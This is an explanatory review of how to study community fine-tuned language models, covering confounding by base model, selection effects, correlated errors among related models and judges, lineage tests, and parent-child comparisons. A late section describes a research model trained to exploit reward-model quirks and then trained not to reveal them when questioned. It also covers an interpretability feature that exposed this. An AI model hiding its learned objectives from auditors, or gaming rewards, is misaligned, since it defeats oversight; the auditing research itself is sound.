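Asking a model for many answers gives a fairer measure of its variety, but it can't show why one released model is less varied than another. To find out what preference tuning did, a researcher would need two versions of the same model that differ only in that tuning. Hobbyists seldom publish such pairs, so conclusions about community models rest on comparing models that also differ in other ways, and those differences can produce a false result.

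### How the base model can reverse a comparison

Suppose hobbyists have made 200 models from two base models, and someone measures how often each model agrees with a user's mistake. Suppose also that DPO lowers this rate by five percentage points on either base.

| Training | Tunes of base A | Tunes of base B | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 80 models at 20% | 20 models at 40% | 24% |
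| SFT, then DPO | 20 models at 15% | 80 models at 35% | 31% |

Average agreement is seven points higher among models trained with DPO because people who used DPO mostly chose base B, whose fine-tuned models agree more often however they were trained. The gap therefore doesn't show that DPO raised agreement. The base model is a confounder, meaning that it is related both to the training a model received and to how the model behaves.

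The Open LLM Leaderboard has the same problem on a large scale. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, studied the 4,576 models on its second version. They first had to identify each model's original base, because the leaderboard's "Base model" column usually named another fine-tune. Using other columns, they identified the base for 3,360 models.

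They then looked at how scores on the six tests rise and fall together. Three patterns accounted for 97 per cent of the variation across the whole leaderboard, but the patterns depended on the base model. They were almost the same for tunes of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, but different for tunes of Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 9B and the smallest Qwen2.5. When the team hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B tunes and used a program to estimate them, the errors were smaller when the program used only tunes of that base than when it used the whole leaderboard.

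A causal structure appeared only after Jin and colleagues separated the models, over 1,500 according to the abstract, by base. They assumed that a few hidden abilities determine the scores and that fine-tuning acts on those abilities. Within each base, they split the scores into statistically independent sources of variation, then searched for one set of abilities, in one order of influence, that could reproduce the sources found in every base. The best result was a chain in which general problem-solving influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematics.

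The chain fits models tuned from four base models. Including Qwen2 7B made the fit worse, and the fitted relationships were often poor for other base models. The conclusion does not cover Mistral-7B, from which NeuralHermes, Zephyr and the contaminated merges descend. The last link, between the "instruction following" and "mathematics" abilities, may come partly from a score they share. The "instruction following" ability is a mixture of the instruction-following and mathematics scores, and the "mathematics" ability is almost identical to the mathematics score.

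### When several things change at once

Jin and colleagues also showed experimentally how misleading a released model can be. They used SFT to train four base models on IFEval, the test of exact formatting instructions, and compared the results with the average of the leaderboard's instruct models from the same bases, excluding those specialized in mathematics. The table gives scores in per cent.

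| Base model | IFEval: base | IFEval: SFT on IFEval | IFEval: instruct models | MATH: base | MATH: SFT on IFEval | MATH: instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 50 | 53 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 50 | 61 | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36 | 55 | 82 | 29 | 32 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 63 | 57 | 13 | 12 | 17 |

The controlled runs give only weak support for a link from instruction following to mathematics, although the team reads the gains on MATH as support for it. Llama gained 38 points on IFEval and nothing on MATH. Qwen2.5 14B gained 3 points on MATH, while the instruct models built on it scored 26 points above the base model. Those models also followed instructions better than the team's version did, but their makers probably trained them on mathematics too. Someone with only the released models could have attributed all 26 points to better instruction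 following.

It is also hard to tell what caused a preference-tuned model's behavior, because a hobbyist who switches datasets often changes beta, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data as well. BramVanroy trained a model with a very low beta on preference pairs that were unusually easy to tell apart, and either could have caused its garbled output.

Model size also varies across a leaderboard, and its effect can be mistaken for an ability. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variation in leaderboard scores and named it "Artificial General Ability". In a thesis on construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, Kearns found a similar factor in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. It explained 72 per cent of the shared variation, and Kearns argued that it reflects model size. In Kearns's preferred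 analysis, which includes size, two smaller factors replace it, explaining 41 and 36 per cent.

But almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, appeared when the analysis left size out and only rescaled the scores so that differences near the top and bottom of a test counted for more. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the general factor. Allowing for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the resemblance but not most of it. Kearns also warns that the analysis can't establish causes.

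### Undisclosed data and unpublished models

Neither method helps when nobody knows what a model trained on. The rise in Marcoroni's TruthfulQA score, for example, could have come from contamination or from ordinary improvement. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes that even developers who publish their weights may keep training data private, for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. Limiting a study to well-documented models avoids guesswork, but it may exclude models whose developers had a reason to disclose little about their training.

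Researchers also see only what developers choose to publish. According to Kearns, the leaderboard made results public and permanent once a developer had submitted a model, so nobody could withdraw a bad score. But the scoring program was also public, so developers could still test variants privately and submit only the best.

Besides inflating scores, this kind of selection can create a correlation between two unrelated traits. Suppose half of all tuned models are skilled, and half of the models in each group, skilled and unskilled, write long answers. A judge rewards both skill and length, and makers discard any model that has neither. Three equally large groups remain: skilled and long, skilled and brief, and unskilled and long. Every brief model on the Hub is skilled, compared with half of the long ones. A researcher who studied only the published models would conclude that long answers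 go with low skill, although the two were unrelated among all the models trained.

### How much 1,500 related models can tell us

Models with a common ancestor often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers 349 leaderboard models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random guesses. A shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer 6.6. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when their architectures and developers differed.

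Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of models across the whole Hub, such as licence, language and task, and found that related models were more alike than random pairs. Less predictably, two tunes of the same parent were more alike than either was like the parent, so the changes people make tend to go in the same direction. The study did not compare behaviour. If behaviour follows the same pattern, fifty hobbyists who tune one model on the same popular dataset could all end up with models that give longer answers, and the result would look like fifty separate confirmations.

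A standard formula shows how much such duplication costs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use it for groups of judge models, but it applies equally to a family of tuned models:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models in the family, and $\rho$ is the correlation between models in it on the measured quantity. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent models that would estimate an average equally well.

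If 1,500 models belong to 30 families of 50, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5, each family counts as $50/(1+49\times0.5)=1.96$ independent models, and all 30 together count as about 59. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the standard error of their average is 1.3 points, compared with 0.26 points if all 1,500 models were independent.

Adding more models from the same families hardly helps. With 100 models in each family, the total rises to 3,000 but the effective number stays at about 59. Adding one new family of 50 models raises the effective number by almost two. The result also depends on the correlation within families: the original 1,500 models are equivalent to 254 independent models if it is 0.1, and to 33 if it is 0.9.

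Researchers have to measure this correlation for each behaviour, and 0.5 is only an illustration. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors within a family were not distinguishably more alike than errors across families. But the errors in single answers from different models were still correlated at 0.59. The calculation above treats the 30 families as independent, so if they also share errors, its result of 59 is too high.

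Studies of the leaderboard have treated related models differently. Ilić and Gignac used clustering and their own judgment to remove redundant models, which cut the set from 3,862 to 591. Kearns kept every model with complete results.

### Tracing lineage when the model card is silent

Grouping models by family requires knowing which ones are related. Where the card doesn't say, researchers can test the models themselves.

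Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, placed 1,018 models on a map by measuring how probable each one found the same 10,000 pieces of text. For each model, the log-probabilities form a list of 10,000 numbers. The team subtracts the model's own average and then the average across models for each text, which leaves a vector $q_i$ for model $i$. The distance between two vectors approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that appears in the RLHF objective:

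$$2\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i,p_j)\approx\frac{\|q_i-q_j\|^2}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts. A seven-billion-parameter model takes about ten minutes on one graphics card, and nobody has to run every pair of models against each other.

Models of the same type cluster together on the map. An unofficial copy of Llama 3 8B is almost exactly where the original is, at a divergence of 0.000005 bits per byte. A version named for ORPO, a form of preference tuning, is at 0.010, and one named for DPO is at 0.101. But models can be close on the map without one being derived from the other. The ten models closest to DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter base include one of Mistral's instruct models, at 1.36. The texts used for the comparison are ordinary documents, not conversations, so a tuned model could stay close to its base model on the map and still respond to users quite differently.

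A test of the weights gives stronger evidence of descent. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, set by the random numbers at the start of training. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. If the models share an origin, each unit tends to match the one in the same position. Otherwise, the matches fall in random order, so the team can calculate the exact probability of seeing so much agreement by chance. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had trained on an additional 750 billion tokens. Shuffling the units could defeat this version, so the team built another that realigns them first.

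When a model is available only through a chat service, outsiders have only its outputs from which to infer its origins. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model was derived from another by giving both short random prompts and checking whether their next tokens match more often than with a set of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the links they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the links that existed. Heavy retraining can hide a model's parent, and two models trained on similar data can look like parent and child.

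These tests can show whether two models descend from the same weights, but not whether they share training data. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one trained on the other's answers. A Llama tune and a Mistral tune that both used UltraFeedback would therefore count as independent, though GPT-4's ratings shaped both. This gap is serious for preference tuning because hobbyists copy one another's data and settings.

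### When the judge shares the fault

A judge model adds errors of its own, which can resemble those of the models it scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. If a hobbyist's tuning corrected a mistake that the judge still makes, the tuned model would lose points for the correction.

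Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons, treating every vote as independent showed a significant difference between two systems that a proper test did not.

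Three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between a leading company's model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong judges alone.

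Choosing judges from different companies therefore does not reliably make them independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from another model family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the judge, and the two most similar models came from different families. The experiment had only two judges, but its results are consistent with Hossain and colleagues' recommendation to measure shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted labels.

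### Comparing each model with its direct parent

The best design available for community models compares each tuned model with the model its maker started from. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of true quality $q$ and an error $b$ that depends on features the judge overrates. The difference between child $c$ and parent $p$ is

$$s_c-s_p=(q_c-q_p)+(b_c-b_p)$$

Comparing a tuned model with its parent cancels out whatever the tuned model inherited unchanged, including the base model's strengths and any sycophancy from earlier training. The judge's bias cancels out only if both models' answers contain the same amount of whatever it overrates. If tuning doubled the length of the answers, a judge biased toward length will score the tuned model higher even if its answers are no better.

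In practice, the comparison would go like this:

1. Find the direct parent on the model card or in the merge recipe, and confirm the relationship from the weights.
2. Give parent and child the same prompts, with the same settings, and collect several answers to each.
3. Have judges with dissimilar errors score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Where possible, add a measure that needs no judge, such as length or a checkable answer.
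4. Average the differences within each family, and then average across families, so that a family of 50 counts once.

Grouping models by parent still matters after the parent's score has been subtracted from each child's. All the children of one parent are compared with the same score, so if that score happens to be too low, every child appears to have improved. If parent and child scores have equal random noise and nothing else varies, two siblings' differences from the parent have a correlation of 0.5. Collecting many more answers from the parent reduces this correlation.

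Merged models need separate treatment because they have several parents and can belong to more than one family. A researcher could compare a merged model with each parent, but would then have to count the families it connects as one. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their analysis of family resemblance for a similar reason.

Jin and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of fine-tuning separately for each base, which this design makes possible. It can show that the models hobbyists published from a given parent agree with users more often than the parent does, but not whether the data, the beta or the learning rate was responsible, because the maker chose all three. It also can't recover the variants that makers discarded or correct an error that every judge shares. If most families used the same few datasets, an average across 30 families is still largely a test of those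 datasets.

### Laboratory evidence under the same test

Controlled studies avoid the problem of simultaneous changes, but most still use very few base models. Blank and colleagues changed the teachers behind the preference pairs 15 times, but every student started from the same OLMo 3 checkpoint, which counts as one family by the standard above. This matters because the same data can affect base models differently. In the SFT runs of Jin and colleagues, identical training data raised Qwen2.5 7B's MATH score by five points and lowered Gemma's by one.

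The models are also small. The largest model Rafailov and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion weights, was the most robust to over-optimization, so results from small models may exaggerate the danger for large ones. Small models can also miss effects that occur in large ones. Hossain and colleagues trained three small open models with GRPO to test whether reinforcement learning makes judges' errors more alike. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This counts against reinforcement learning as the sole explanation for the strong correlation among leading companies' models, but training small adapters on three models is a poor approximation of how those companies train theirs.

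Many experiments replace human raters with a program, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model, so they leave out the mistakes real raters make. Production systems are trained on real people's ratings, but outsiders can't examine the reward model behind Claude 2 or the ratings behind the GPT-4o update.

### A model with a known fault

Researchers can avoid guessing at the cause of a fault by training the fault into a model themselves. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the model with its training data. They were repeating an earlier Anthropic experiment in which four teams tried to discover what was wrong with a model.

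The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained it on synthetic documents describing about 50 quirks that reward models supposedly favour, such as recommending films, urging people to vote and writing whole numbers with decimal places. They then had the model write several answers to each prompt and used a classifier to count how many of the relevant quirks each answer contained. For DPO, they used the two answers with the most quirks as the preferred answers and the two with the fewest as the rejected ones. A final round of DPO trained the model not to reveal what it had learned.

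The team knew exactly what was in the preference pairs, so it could leave out five quirks and test for them afterwards. DPO increased those five as well as the quirks in the pairs, so the model had learned something more general than a list of habits. SFT on the high-scoring answers generalized less well to the omitted quirks. No community model allows this test, since nobody knows in advance which habits its preference data reward.

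Researchers who already know a model's fault can also check whether an investigator's answer is right. After the last round of training, questioning the model no longer revealed the cause. A tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features did find a feature that was active both when the model used a quirk and when it read the documents about the quirks. The team had no outside investigators this time and doesn't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the cause.

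The experiment's controls make it less realistic. The model was trained on descriptions of every quirk, including the five missing from the pairs, whereas a hobbyist's model has to learn a judge's tastes from the pairs alone. The reward counted quirks and ignored quality, so the experiment didn't test the usual difficulty of telling a useful long answer from a padded one. Unneeded decimals are also easier to define than undeserved agreement. Language models set the reward and measured the result, so an error common to both would raise the reward and the final score together. The experiment also used only one starting model, which Meta had already preference-tuned.

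### What field evidence does well

Even without controls, one example is enough to show that a failure can occur. BramVanroy's model shows that near-perfect training figures don't guarantee a usable model, whatever caused the fault.

Users also find faults early, as they did with ChatGPT's repeated jokes and the TruthfulQA prompts in Nectar. People who use a model for stories, homework and customer support will run into faults that benchmark makers didn't think to test for.

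The range of recipes is another advantage. Kearns reports that the second leaderboard covered 64 architectures, with models from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. If a fault appears in one recipe out of a hundred, a laboratory that tries four recipes has a 4 per cent chance of seeing it. With 300 independent recipes, the chance is 95 per cent. That chance is lower if the models are related, but a laboratory's four experiments on one base model are related too.

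Public weights and results let outsiders check what developers and researchers claim. When an unidentified model called Miqu-70B leaked from Mistral AI, Zhu and colleagues could confirm from its weights that it descended from Llama 2 70B. Hugging Face had published the detailed results behind every leaderboard average, so Kearns could test the claim of a general ability on different tasks.
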